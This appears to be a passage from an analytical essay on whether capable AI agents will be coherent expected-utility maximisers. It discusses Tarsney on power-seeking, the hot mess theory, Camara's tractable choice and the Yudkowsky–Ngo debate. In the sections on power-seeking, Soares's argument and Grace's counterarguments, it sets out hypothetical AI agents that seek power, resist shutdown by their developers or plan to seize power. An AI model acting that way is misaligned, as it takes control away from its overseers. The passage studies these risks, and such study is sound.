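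A stricter definition gives a stronger result. Suppose a raffle will send the traveller to one of the three cities with equal probability, and money would let her shift the odds slightly towards any city she likes. Unless she is indifferent between all three, she will want the money and accept at least some small risk to get it. Tarsney proves that an agent is practically certain to prefer a range of options that extends another in every direction like this.

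His other two definitions compare how wide the ranges are without requiring one to contain the other. A voucher for Cardiff or Bangkok can then give more power than a ticket to Amsterdam. These definitions cover more choices but support weaker predictions. The looser one guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less, while under the stricter one, the agent is more likely than not to choose more.

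These results support some of Omohundro's predictions. Staying alive never reduces an agent's options, because a living agent could presumably do nothing, which is all a dead one can do. Free information doesn't reduce them either, because the agent can always ignore it. None of this depends on how capable the agent is. But real choices usually remove some options and add others, and the simple definitions may not apply to such choices.

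Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. Suppose a restaurant will serve a diner one of ten dishes at random. The diner can either remove one dish, which gives each of the others a 1/9 chance, or make one dish more likely, which raises its chance to 3/12 and lowers each of the others to 1/12.

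An easily pleased diner gives nine dishes a utility of 1 and the tenth, which they hate, a utility of 0. Removing the tenth dish has an expected utility of 1, and boosting any other dish has an expected utility of 11/12, so this diner removes the tenth dish. A fussy diner gives only one dish a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Removing one of the others has an expected utility of 1/9, and boosting the favourite has an expected utility of 1/4, so this diner boosts the favourite. Both diners are perfectly coherent, but we can't tell which option each will choose without knowing something about their tastes.

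The problem mostly disappears for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximiser could not be in a better situation, because it can choose whatever outcome it likes best. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that predictions about power-seeking are more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. These predictions may be relatively uninformative in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals and great risks.

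The argument that an agent would want absolute power also seems to require less than full expected-utility theory. An agent that can have any outcome for certain doesn't have to weigh probabilities, and only needs a favorite outcome. Someone with circular preferences over pizza toppings might not have a favorite. But if they like every topping better than going hungry, they would still rather choose their own dinner than leave it to someone who might give them nothing. We would need to know how they weigh risks to predict whether they would risk their life for that control.

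A prediction that an agent will seek power also doesn't imply that it will take power from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost power to anyone else. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't give way.

### A powerful hot mess

Predictions about single-minded superintelligences might be wrong if agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent, as the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He considers humans the smartest creatures on the planet and also "total hot messes" who sabotage themselves and keep changing their minds.

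Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by asking 14 people, all of whom had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 animals and other organisms, well-known people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five people, including one who had written a list, ranked everything by intelligence, and a different six ranked everything by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

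Within each group (living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models), the judges ranked the more intelligent members as less coherent. They also considered the models much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. Researchers at Anthropic have since tested the hypothesis by measuring the errors of AI models.

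He also noted that a less coherent agent might still be more effective. Roughly, he suggested that

effective capability = total capability × the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently

Suppose Ann has 100 units of capability and applies 80% of it coherently, while Bob has 1,000 units and applies only 20% coherently. Ann's effective capability is 80 and Bob's is 200, so Bob will usually get more done even though he is less coherent. Ann would overtake him only if his coherent fraction fell below 8%. To know whether greater intelligence makes an agent more effective, we would need to know how quickly the coherent fraction falls as intelligence increases, and we can't learn that from a survey that only ranks things.

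*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured something close to this fraction. It used subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then compared this estimate with the model's performance on a larger task that combined the subtasks. Most models didn't fully use their abilities towards the goal. The estimate of ability is essential because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes, an agent that keeps failing may lack the skill. If a model can't add up prices, its failure to find the cheapest holiday doesn't show that it wasn't pursuing that goal.

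Critics of the survey argued that its judges were ranking how orderly or simple things are rather than how well those things achieve their goals. In the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it needs water, but it may seem more coherent than a rat because its behaviour is easier to describe. Sohl-Dickstein had himself raised the similar possibility that crows are as coherent as sea anemones but do more things we don't understand.

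His question to the judges also combined two properties: how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A hospital that treats patients, trains doctors and runs a laboratory might score badly on the first because it has several aims, but it could still score well on the second if the three kinds of work help one another.

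Another commenter pointed out that humans kill amoebas with bleach all the time, and that being more coherent doesn't help the amoebas. The judges ranked the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, but its laws still bind people. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply on another forum, adds that Congress would still pursue useful intermediate goals if it had the power to achieve almost anything it wanted. An agent would therefore need to be only somewhat coherent to be dangerous.

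This objection is right about power, but the survey is still relevant. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that if AI systems are messy, their failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the sustained pursuit of one wrong goal. We might then be right to expect harm but wrong about its cause. But we can't tell from a low ranking for general coherence which particular predictions will fail, because an agent that is incoherent overall may act consistently on some matters, such as its own upkeep.

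### Do long tasks require wanting?

Developers usually want systems that finish the job as well as being intelligent, and a system that keeps undermining itself won't finish it. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argued that success on long tasks therefore goes together with wanting. In his behavioural sense of the word, an agent wants an outcome if it keeps steering back towards it whatever gets in the way, whether or not it feels anything.

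Soares borrowed an illustration from Yudkowsky. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares thought that long projects need this kind of persistence because obstacles that nobody planned for keep arising, and an agent that switched to something new after each one would rarely finish. A persistent agent would also treat its developers' attempts to shut it down as an obstacle.

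He also argued that the agent might not want what its developers trained it to want. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. Pursuing those wants led to descendants fairly reliably until people invented birth control.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments under Soares's post that a system could be good at working out which actions lead to an outcome without wanting that outcome in the sense that matters for AI risk. If someone asks it how to get X, it suggests good ways of getting X and adapts them as problems come up, and if they then ask about Y, it does the same for Y. People can control what such a system "wants" by changing the request, whereas the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people not having that control. Another commenter added that the danger of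 a system's wants seems to depend a lot on how far ahead they extend.

Soares's claim seems right about persistence during a task, but it doesn't show how much else the agent cares about. Another commenter noted that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but won't stop anyone from flipping the board over. Its coherence supports predictions about its next move, but not about what it will do to someone trying to unplug it. A third commenter compared many human wants to an apple-pie business, which opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without trying to keep itself going forever. Such a want could motivate a year of hard work without leading the agent to protect the want from change.

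### An unknown force and an unknown bar

Grace (2022) uses the term "pseudo-agent" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* for a machine that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximiser. No real agent can maximise perfectly, so all of them are pseudo-agents to some degree. Some could be much less like maximisers than humans are. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules about where to move in each situation. It might tidy reliably but never look for a new way to do it, and it would not tend to become more coherent unless one of its rules happened to cause this.

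Such a robot might also sell well. If utility maximisers tend to do damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, their owners will suffer some of that damage and may prefer a less ambitious machine. Grace notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

An agent that tries to become more coherent may not succeed. In Grace's example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears. Its preferences are still circular, because it now prefers apples to bananas, values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples. Grace guesses that repairs like this are less common than ones that help, but doesn't know.

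Grace accepts that several forces push AI systems towards pursuing goals, but points out that nobody has measured how strong they are. Nobody knows how much goal-directedness a disaster requires either. The existence of these forces therefore doesn't tell us whether they will cause a disaster within a given time.

How coherent an agent must be also depends on what its inconsistencies affect and on what is being predicted. Suppose training removes one serious inconsistency from a system each year. If it had to lose three before it could carry out a plan to seize power, that would take three years. But if its remaining inconsistencies were all about pizza, they wouldn't prevent it from starting now.

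## Should an agent with little computing power maximise expected utility at all?

An agent can be consistent only if it can do the necessary calculations. Suppose someone packing for a trip has thirty items to take or leave. If the value of each item doesn't depend on the others, thirty comparisons are enough. But an umbrella matters less with a raincoat in the bag, and a tent is useless without its poles. If all the choices interact like this, the packer may have to compare all 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible combinations.

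With thirty items, a packer who judged a thousand bags a second would need twelve days to judge every possible bag. A computer that judged a billion a second would need about one second, so thirty items are a problem only for a weak agent. With sixty items, the same computer would need more than 36 years. Doubling its speed would let it handle only one more item in the same time, and making it a thousand times faster would add about ten. Strong agents therefore run into the same difficulty as weak ones, but with somewhat more items.

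### Choices that a program can make in time

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Camara asked whether a cleverer method could avoid this search. The paper considers agents that choose among lotteries over many things at once, such as an investor buying shares in hundreds of firms. Some of the menus they face offer two complete packages, while others let the agent make each choice separately and combine the results freely.

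Camara adds an axiom called tractability to the usual ones. It requires that some program can choose from every menu in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menu's description. If the power is two, doubling the length of the description can quadruple the time. Checking every bag fails this test, because each extra item makes the description slightly longer but doubles the work. The axiom is lenient, since it would allow even a power of a hundred, which would be too slow in practice.

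Suppose also that the agent doesn't care which source a gain comes from, as with money from different shares. Camara proved that if such an agent is tractable and fits expected-utility theory, it behaves exactly as if it made each choice alone and ignored the rest. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing. The agent's utility function has to be a sum with one term for each choice:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

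This is a severe restriction. If an investor cares only about her total income, her utility splits up like this only when every extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. She must then value a coin flip for $100 the same as a certain $50. If she is at all cautious, her choices can't both be tractable and maximise expected utility.

The proof rewrites a hard logic puzzle as a choice from a menu of lotteries. Suppose a host has a list of requests such as "invite Ann or leave out Bob", each naming two people, and wants to satisfy as many as possible. For each guest, Camara constructs two lotteries, one for inviting them and one for leaving them out, so that the best combination of lotteries gives the best guest list. Anyone who could always choose well from such menus could therefore solve these puzzles quickly, and computer scientists have shown that a quick general method for solving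 them would also solve hundreds of other notoriously hard problems. So even if people aren't really computers, a person who could make these choices reliably would have a very valuable talent.

When the sources of gain aren't interchangeable, the agent has a little more freedom. Someone deciding where to live, whether to buy sunscreen and whether to buy a winter coat can work out the best purchases for each possible city, then choose the city. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. It lets some choices interact, but only if the network of interactions is sparse enough.

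### Half the prize

Camara showed that an agent that can't pursue its goal perfectly in the time available may do better by making choices that don't fit any utility function.

Camara's simplest example is a person who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. She is offered two fruits and chooses, for each, whether to receive it if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails. The same toss decides both. Choosing heads for one and tails for the other guarantees her something to eat. But if she considers each fruit alone, heads and tails look equally good, so she may choose heads for both and get nothing if the coin lands tails.

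The loss can be much worse with more choices. Suppose a raffle has 100 tickets, one of which will win, and someone makes 98 choices numbered 1 to 98. Each choice is between a dollar if the ticket with that number wins and a dollar if ticket 99 or ticket 100 wins. Her utility is the square root of the total she receives.

If she decides each choice alone, she always prefers two tickets to one. She ends up with a 2% chance of $98, which has an expected utility of 0.02 × √98, or about 0.2. If she had always taken the single ticket whose number matched the choice, she would have had a 98% chance of $1, which has an expected utility of 0.98.

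She can avoid the mistake by making the choices in order, each time picking the best option given the choices already made and assuming that later ones will bring nothing. Computer scientists call this a greedy rule. In the raffle, she first picks tickets 99 and 100. A second dollar on those tickets would add only √2 − 1, or about 0.41, to her utility if one of them won, so she picks the numbered ticket from then on. Her expected utility is 0.02 + 0.97 = 0.99, the highest possible.

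The greedy rule isn't always this good, but Camara proved that it guarantees at least half the best result whenever an extra gain never makes things worse and adds less the more there already is. (A tent and its poles break the second condition, because each is worth more with the other.) For many goals of this kind, no tractable method that fits expected-utility theory can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result, however small. With 10,000 tickets and 9,998 choices, making each choice separately would already achieve only about 2% of the best result.

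The greedy rule violates the Continuity axiom because it gives the first choice absolute priority over later ones. Dropping that axiom would not be enough to rescue expected utility theory, because other good rules violate the theory in different ways. One computes both the separate choices and the greedy ones, then takes whichever set is better, so its apparent preferences change with the available options, and another chooses partly at random.

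So an agent with little computing power could keep its choices coherent and still do badly by its own standards, because the utility function it maximised would not be the one it cares about. An observer who watched the raffle player consider each choice separately would conclude that she didn't mind risk, even though she dislikes it.

All of this depends on unproved conjectures about how hard certain logic puzzles are. Camara uses a different one for each result:

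| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| With interchangeable gains, a tractable and coherent agent decides each choice alone | P ≠ NP: no program solves the puzzles in polynomial time |
| With other gains, it can handle only sparse interactions | No program solves them in less than exponential time, even with a hint of modest length for each size of puzzle |
| For many goals, it can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result | No program solves them in polynomial time, even with such hints |

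Polynomial time here means the fixed-power growth in running time that the tractability axiom allows. P ≠ NP is the weakest of the three assumptions, and 88% of theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed it.

One objection to the theorem is that the impossible menus may be rare. Suppose a program takes a minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. An agent could run it for a minute and guess if it hadn't finished. Camara replied in *Tractable Choice* (2023) that this may be perfectly reasonable, but that the agent then isn't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. This reply works as a defence of the theorem, but a theory that was right 99% of the time would still be very useful to someone who only wants to predict the agent. We also can't infer from Camara's results how often real agents meet the impossible menus.

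People often make each decision separately, which is called narrow bracketing. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) found that 40–43% of subjects fitted this pattern, while at most 15% considered all their choices together.

### Standards that a weak agent could meet

If maximising expected utility is too hard, an agent can use a less demanding standard. Herbert Simon proposed satisficing, in which an agent decides in advance what would be good enough and stops looking when it finds it. Someone selling a car might accept the first offer above $5,000. This takes little computation, since the seller only compares each offer with a fixed number. But the seller still has to choose a sensible threshold, and working out the best one can be as hard as the original problem. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), say that Simon's work describes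 many real decisions well but never became a general account of how limited agents should choose.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak asked for even less. His 1986 account of minimal rationality sets a lower limit on how well an agent must reason to count as rational. Given its beliefs and desires, the agent must do some, but not necessarily all, of the things that seem appropriate. A man who wants to keep his house dry and hears thunder might close the bedroom window and forget the kitchen one. He is still minimally rational. If he never did anything about the rain, though, we would doubt that he wanted a dry house. Many weak agents could meet this standard, but it supports only vague predictions, such as that the man will close some windows, without specifying which.

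Russell and Subramanian, who are computer scientists, apply the idea of doing as well as possible to programs instead of actions. A perfectly rational agent would take the best action at every moment, but working out the best action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. Many AI researchers had settled for programs that would eventually find the right answer, but a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. The statistician I. J. Good suggested that an agent should also take into account the time it spends thinking, and choose how much to think as well as what to do. But deciding how much to think also takes thought, and is often harder than the original decision.

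"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" proposes bounded optimality as an alternative to perfect rationality. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. The paper's example is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose each letter reaches the sorting gate one second after a camera photographs it, and the machine can run one of three programs. The first reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes two seconds, which is too late for every letter. The second takes half a second and gets 80% right, and the third takes 0.9 seconds and gets 90% right. The third program is the best of these, even though it sends one letter in ten to the wrong place. A perfectly rational sorter would make fewer mistakes, but this machine can't run one.

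Bounded optimality applies expected utility to the choice of program. A machine's designer should pick the program with the highest expected performance, but the program doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, and its individual choices may be inconsistent. A very weak agent can therefore be bounded-optimal if its makers, or natural selection, have searched hard enough for the best program. The agent usually can't do this search itself, because it may take far more computing than the agent will ever have.

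Computational limits can even help agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players would both do well by cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If players with unlimited reasoning ability play a known number of rounds, both should defect in the last one, which removes any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian mention a theorem by Abraham Neyman that players with limited memory can sustain near-complete cooperation. In the simplest case, a player can't plan to defect in the last round because it can't count the rounds.

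### Is it better to be closer to coherent?

A weak agent might treat coherence as an ideal and get as close to it as it can. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel defend this approach for beliefs. They measure an agent's incoherence by the distance from its probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. According to Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022), Staffel shows that an incoherent agent can always move towards coherence in some way that is guaranteed to make its beliefs more accurate and reduce its possible losses to a Dutch book.

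The person from the earlier Dutch book gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. If they buy a bet that pays $1 on each side at those odds, they lose 30 cents however the coin lands. If they first lower both probabilities by 7.5 percentage points, they lose only 15 cents. Their probabilities also become more accurate. The sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.65 to about 0.62 if the coin lands heads, and from 0.45 to about 0.42 if it lands tails.

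But only some moves have this guarantee. The same person could become coherent by keeping tails at 70% and cutting heads to 30%. Nobody could then make a Dutch book against them, but if the coin landed heads, their error would rise from 0.65 to 0.98. For a fair coin, their average error would rise from 0.55 to 0.58, so they would have been better off staying inconsistent. Konek also argues that the size of an agent's possible Dutch-book losses is a poor measure of how well its beliefs guide its actions.

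How coherent an agent is can also depend on luck. The decision theorist Boris Babic pointed out that an incoherent agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule may become more or less coherent depending on what it learns. Suppose someone about to see a playing card assigns probabilities of 50% each to red and black, 25% each to spades and clubs, and 30% each to hearts and diamonds. The red suits add up to 60% when they should add up to 50%. If this person learns that the card is black, Bayes' rule gives spades and clubs 50% each, and the inconsistency is gone. If they learn that it is red, the same rule gives hearts and diamonds 60% each, and the excess doubles from 10 to 20 points.

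Inconsistencies can also cancel other mistakes. Suppose a baker always expects 20% more customers than actually come, but bakes 20% fewer loaves than her forecast calls for. On a day with 100 customers, she expects 120 and bakes 96. If she removed the inconsistency by trusting her forecast, she would throw away 20 loaves instead of being 4 short.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind in 1956. If several quantities trade off against each other and we can't achieve the ideal ratio between two of them, we generally shouldn't aim for the ideal ratio between any of them. Some philosophers have used this to argue against approximating ideals of rationality. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it shows much less, because the best achievable state can still share some features with the ideal, and because the result covers only quantities that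 trade off. He seems right that it isn't a general argument against getting closer to coherence, but it does mean we can't assume that fixing any one incoherence helps.

For choices, the philosopher David Thorstad's *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives an example with three cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

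A buyer who always takes the cheapest car, and looks at safety only to break ties, has transitive preferences. But this is a bad rule, because the buyer will give up three stars of safety to save a dollar. Ignoring price differences under $1,000 is an easy improvement. Suppose car A is safer than car B, B is safer than car C, and each costs less than $1,000 more than the next. The buyer now prefers A to B and B to C. But if A costs $1,200 more than C, the buyer prefers C to A, and the preferences are circular. Going back to the cheapest-car rule would make them transitive again, but the buyer would choose worse cars.

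With only three cars, the buyer could avoid circular preferences by valuing each star at, say, $500, which would make car A the best choice. But setting a fixed price for every feature gets harder as the features multiply and interact, so a weak agent may do better with a rough rule that is usually sensible.

Thorstad also argues that agents with limited time should have several quick rules for different situations, because no quick rule works well everywhere. Each new rule tends to improve the agent's judgments, but also makes it more likely that two rules will give different answers to the same question. Adding rules could therefore make an agent more capable but less coherent.

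### A cricket, a worm and a crab

Some choices look inconsistent only because an observer has overlooked something relevant. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) models an animal that gains food at the fastest possible rate. In the model, the animal can prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, because the food in front of it may soon disappear or a better food may soon come back. Natural selection could therefore favour choices that seem to violate transitivity.

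A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a bird meets two of these foods at a time, and there is nothing else to eat that day:

| Food | Time the bird needs to eat it | Time before it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Cricket | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Worm | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Crab | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

Given a cricket and a worm, a bird should eat the cricket first, because the worm will still be there afterwards. Given a worm and a crab, it should eat the worm first and then the crab. Given a cricket and a crab, it should take the crab, the bigger meal, because whichever it leaves will escape. The bird has chosen cricket over worm, worm over crab and crab over cricket, and has eaten as much as possible every time.

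The time each option takes matters for people too. *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, a University of Bristol press release about the study, gives the example of a developer who renovates one house at a time. Because the renovations take different lengths of time, house B may be a better buy than house A when they are the only two available, but A may be better when house C is also available.

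The economist Herbert Gintis replied, in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), that the results were not anomalous, because the animal has more than three options. The bird is choosing between a cricket followed by a worm and a worm alone, rather than between a cricket and a worm. If a cricket and a worm are worth 1 each and the crab is worth 2, its choices are worth 2 against 1, 3 against 2 and 2 against 1, and one utility function fits all of them. A forum post, *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, makes the similar point that preferring A to B when more B is likely to turn up later doesn't imply preferring A to B in all circumstances.

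Gintis's reply seems right, and it does more than redescribe outcomes until the choices fit the theory. His description reflects the bird's need for food, and it can be tested, because the circle should vanish if the worm and the crab stop disappearing. In the same article, the behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty suggested training animals on foods with different chances of disappearing and reappearing. The greedy raffle player is a different case, because Camara has already counted everything the player cares about and the player's rule still doesn't fit expected-utility theory. An observer who sees only a circle of choices can't tell which of these two kinds of agent made them.

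### What would bounded coherence be?

Beliefs can also look inconsistent because thinking takes time. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent rated a theorem and a lemma together as more likely than it had earlier rated the theorem alone. He points out in Arbital that the agent never held both opinions at once. To avoid ever changing its answer like this, it would have to consider every useful lemma before answering any question.

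Yudkowsky offers two weaker ideas of coherence that an advanced agent might satisfy. The first is that a theory of rationality exists for limited agents, including rules for being uncertain about mathematics, and that advanced agents will strictly obey it as far as humans can tell. He finds this quite plausible but admits that there is a large gap where the theory should be. The second is that humans won't be able to predict any particular large inconsistency in such an agent, and he thinks practical conclusions should rest on this idea.

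Camara's work gives some support to the claim about prediction. For any finite list of menus, a tractable program can store the best choice for each and use its ordinary method for the rest. So if people can identify a menu on which an agent will choose badly, and can work out the right choice, the agent's makers can add it as an exception. The agent will still go wrong on other menus that nobody has identified.

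But each exception uses memory and time, and a weak agent has little of either. Anyone who knows which shortcuts it takes can often predict its mistakes. For example, a packer who considers each of the thirty items separately will probably take both the umbrella and the raincoat, and leave both the tent and its poles at home.

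## What evidence would a general claim about agents need?

A claim about all agents, or all capable ones, is harder to check than a prediction about one agent, such as that a hurried packer will forget the tent poles. Many of the agents the general claim covers don't exist yet, and an observer who chooses the utilities after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour fit the claim.

In a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo asked what successful predictions people had made with expected-utility theory, in economics or elsewhere. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much better evidence than anything in economics, because natural selection had shaped humans to run around the savanna and they had also gone to the moon.

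Yudkowsky also offered some everyday predictions. People have stronger and weaker desires, expect some events more than others, and act accordingly. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. Ngo replied that it is easy to fit a theory to facts everyone already knows, and that if the theory was as deep as Yudkowsky claimed, it should also reveal something new about agents that we can already observe.

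Yudkowsky said the theory rarely yields new predictions, because people have usually made the same ones already for shallower reasons. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy orgasms. That prediction sounds like common sense, even though we might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills if evolution hadn't shaped our minds. He added that there are only two major examples of general optimisers to study, natural selection and humans, and we have already seen what both did. Ngo thought this made it more worrying that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about either.

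### Old facts and new ones

Yudkowsky is right that a fact can be good evidence even if everyone already knows it. A jury can convict the butler on fingerprints that the police collected before anyone suspected him. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the fingerprints are if the butler did it than if someone else did.

Everyday predictions are weak evidence for expected-utility theory when the ordinary view that people pursue what they want predicts nearly the same thing. Suppose expected-utility theory gives a 99% chance that a trader will look for a way round a new regulation, and the ordinary view gives 98%. If the trader does so, the odds in favour of expected-utility theory over the ordinary view rise by a factor of 99/98, or about 1.01.

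The moon landing is better evidence, but it mainly shows that humans can plan well in circumstances very unlike those that shaped them. It doesn't show that their preferences satisfy the Independence axiom, and some of the engineers would presumably have made the choices Allais described, which violate it. People could also reach the moon by making rough plans and correcting their mistakes.

Ngo's best point was that someone who already knows the answer can easily convince themselves that an elegant theory implied it all along. They can't do this with a result they haven't seen, which is why scientists value advance predictions. Yudkowsky replied that he allowed for this by being less confident. If he were lost in a forest, he would still guess which way was north, but he wouldn't trust his guess as much as a map. Lowering his confidence is sensible, but it doesn't help other people decide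 whether to trust his conclusions.

Economists have used expected utility theory to make sharper predictions, with mixed results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory makes faulty predictions about people's decisions in many real-life situations. Yudkowsky had something broader in mind than the economists' theory. But if these failures don't refute the broader version, its defenders need to explain what evidence would count against it.

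### Thermodynamics and probability

Yudkowsky accepted that his case was weaker than an argument from thermodynamics. If someone proposed a perpetual motion machine, he would simply tell them that nobody can build one.

Expected-utility theory is harder to test than thermodynamics because nobody has an instrument that measures utility the way a thermometer measures temperature. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/600 = 50% of the heat into work. Physicists can measure both temperatures independently of the engine's efficiency, so a report of 60% would conflict with the theory. They would look for a hidden source of energy, and if they couldn't find one after many such reports, they would have to reconsider the theory. Observers usually infer utility from choices. They can still use some choices to predict others, but only if they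 stop adjusting the utilities before they look at the others.

Ngo thought that probability theory had made successful new predictions, mostly through the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities tends towards a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that he could then count every expected-utility algorithm as a success for his theory, but this seemed too easy to him.

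Suppose someone tosses a coin 10,000 times. If the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, there is about a 95% chance of getting between 4,900 and 5,100 heads. If they get 5,400, they will conclude that the coin is biased or the tosses weren't independent, not that probability theory is wrong. Similarly, no experiment could refute the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but an experiment could show that a particular kind of agent doesn't satisfy its axioms.

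Yudkowsky later made a similar point in a comment, suggesting that we ask how we know that something in the world is close to the abstraction. This is a good reply to anyone who wants new predictions from the theorem itself. But just as a casino owner who knows probability theory still has to test the dice, he still needs evidence that real agents are close to the abstraction.

### A prediction about bacteria

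John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, responded to Ngo's challenge with the example of a bacterium in a comment on the published debate. A bacterium needs energy, carried in a molecule called ATP, as well as amino acids, membrane fats and other substances. It can often turn substance A into B and B back into A, because its surroundings are sometimes rich in one and sometimes in the other. If the round trip burns energy, we would expect the bacterium not to do both at once.

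Wentworth extended this to any number of substances. He predicted that, at any given time, we can assign a value to each substance such that the cell suppresses, or at least doesn't promote, every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. More than one set of values might work.

Some patterns of reactions would break this rule. Suppose a cell uses one ATP to turn A into B, another to turn B into C, and a third to turn C back into A. Like the traveller with the three taxis, it would use up resources to end where it started. If an ATP is worth 1 and its breakdown products are worth nothing, B must be worth at least 1 more than A, C at least 1 more than B, and A at least 1 more than C. A would then have to be worth at least 3 more than itself, which is impossible.

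Wentworth expected some exceptions, because cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly to a change. So he also predicted that when a cell seems to waste resources, we will usually find it is doing something useful we hadn't understood. If biologists looked and found nothing, he would count this as a very big strike against expected-utility theory. But biologists can always look a little longer, so it would help to agree beforehand on how long to look and what counts as useful.

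This prediction involves no gambles, so it tests only whether the cell has consistent values. Wentworth also sketched a prediction that does involve uncertainty, about stored resources such as fat. Suppose a unit of fat is worth 10 to an organism in a famine and 1 otherwise. If the organism stores fat as though the chance of famine were 20%, a unit is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. The prediction is that it will store other resources as though the chance were also 20%.

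Wentworth's main prediction was less new than it seemed. Liebermeister (2014), in *How enzyme economy shapes metabolic fluxes*, had derived nearly the same principle from the cost of making enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions. He gave each substance an "economic potential", which reflects how much enzyme work has gone into making it. In a cell with the best possible enzyme levels, every active enzyme must earn its cost. If a reaction is useful only for what it produces, then

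rise in economic potential × rate of the reaction = cost of the enzyme

For example, if the enzyme's burden on the cell is 2 units and the reaction runs at a rate of 10, the potential must rise by 0.2. Because every enzyme places some burden on the cell, the potential must always rise. Liebermeister showed that suitable potentials exist if and only if the cell's active reactions contain no futile combination, such as a cycle that uses up enzymes without any benefit.

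A biologist could therefore predict this without a general theory of agents, as Yudkowsky said usually happens. A successful prediction would support the idea that natural selection makes cells efficient, but it wouldn't tell us much about minds.

Wentworth said he hadn't seen any experimental results on his prediction. Reznik, Mehta and Segrè tested a related idea in *Flux Imbalance Analysis and the Sensitivity of Cellular Growth* (2013). They modelled a cell as maximising its growth and calculated a "shadow price" for each substance, which measures how much growth would change if its supply changed slightly. They then compared these prices with earlier measurements of yeast that was short of glucose, nitrogen or phosphate.

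The substances that mattered most in the model were generally the ones that limited the yeast's growth. The strength of the rank correlation was 0.59 for glucose, 0.66 for phosphate and 0.74 for nitrogen, where 1 is a perfect match. Some substances were exceptions, such as glutamate, which should have limited growth when glucose was scarce but didn't seem to. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the substances that mattered most also varied less after a sudden change in food. These results suggest that treating cells as optimisers can teach us something about them. But Reznik and colleagues didn't check whether cells suppress the reactions that lose value.

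Even if Wentworth's prediction were right about every bacterium, we couldn't conclude that capable agents are coherent. Bacteria are weak agents that natural selection has been optimising for billions of years. A newly trained AI system might be far more capable, but training might have removed much less of its wasteful behaviour.

### Simple goals and simple rules

Wentworth's prediction can be proved wrong because he decided in advance that the outcomes were amounts of substances. If he had let the values depend on a cell's entire history, he could have found values to fit any cycle, just as Shah found a utility function for twitching. So the first step in testing a claim about agents is to decide what counts as an outcome before looking at the behaviour.

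The second is to prefer simple utility functions. A participant in an online discussion of coherence arguments proposed that highly capable agents will tend to behave in ways we can explain with simple utility functions, not just with simple policies (rules for what to do in each situation).

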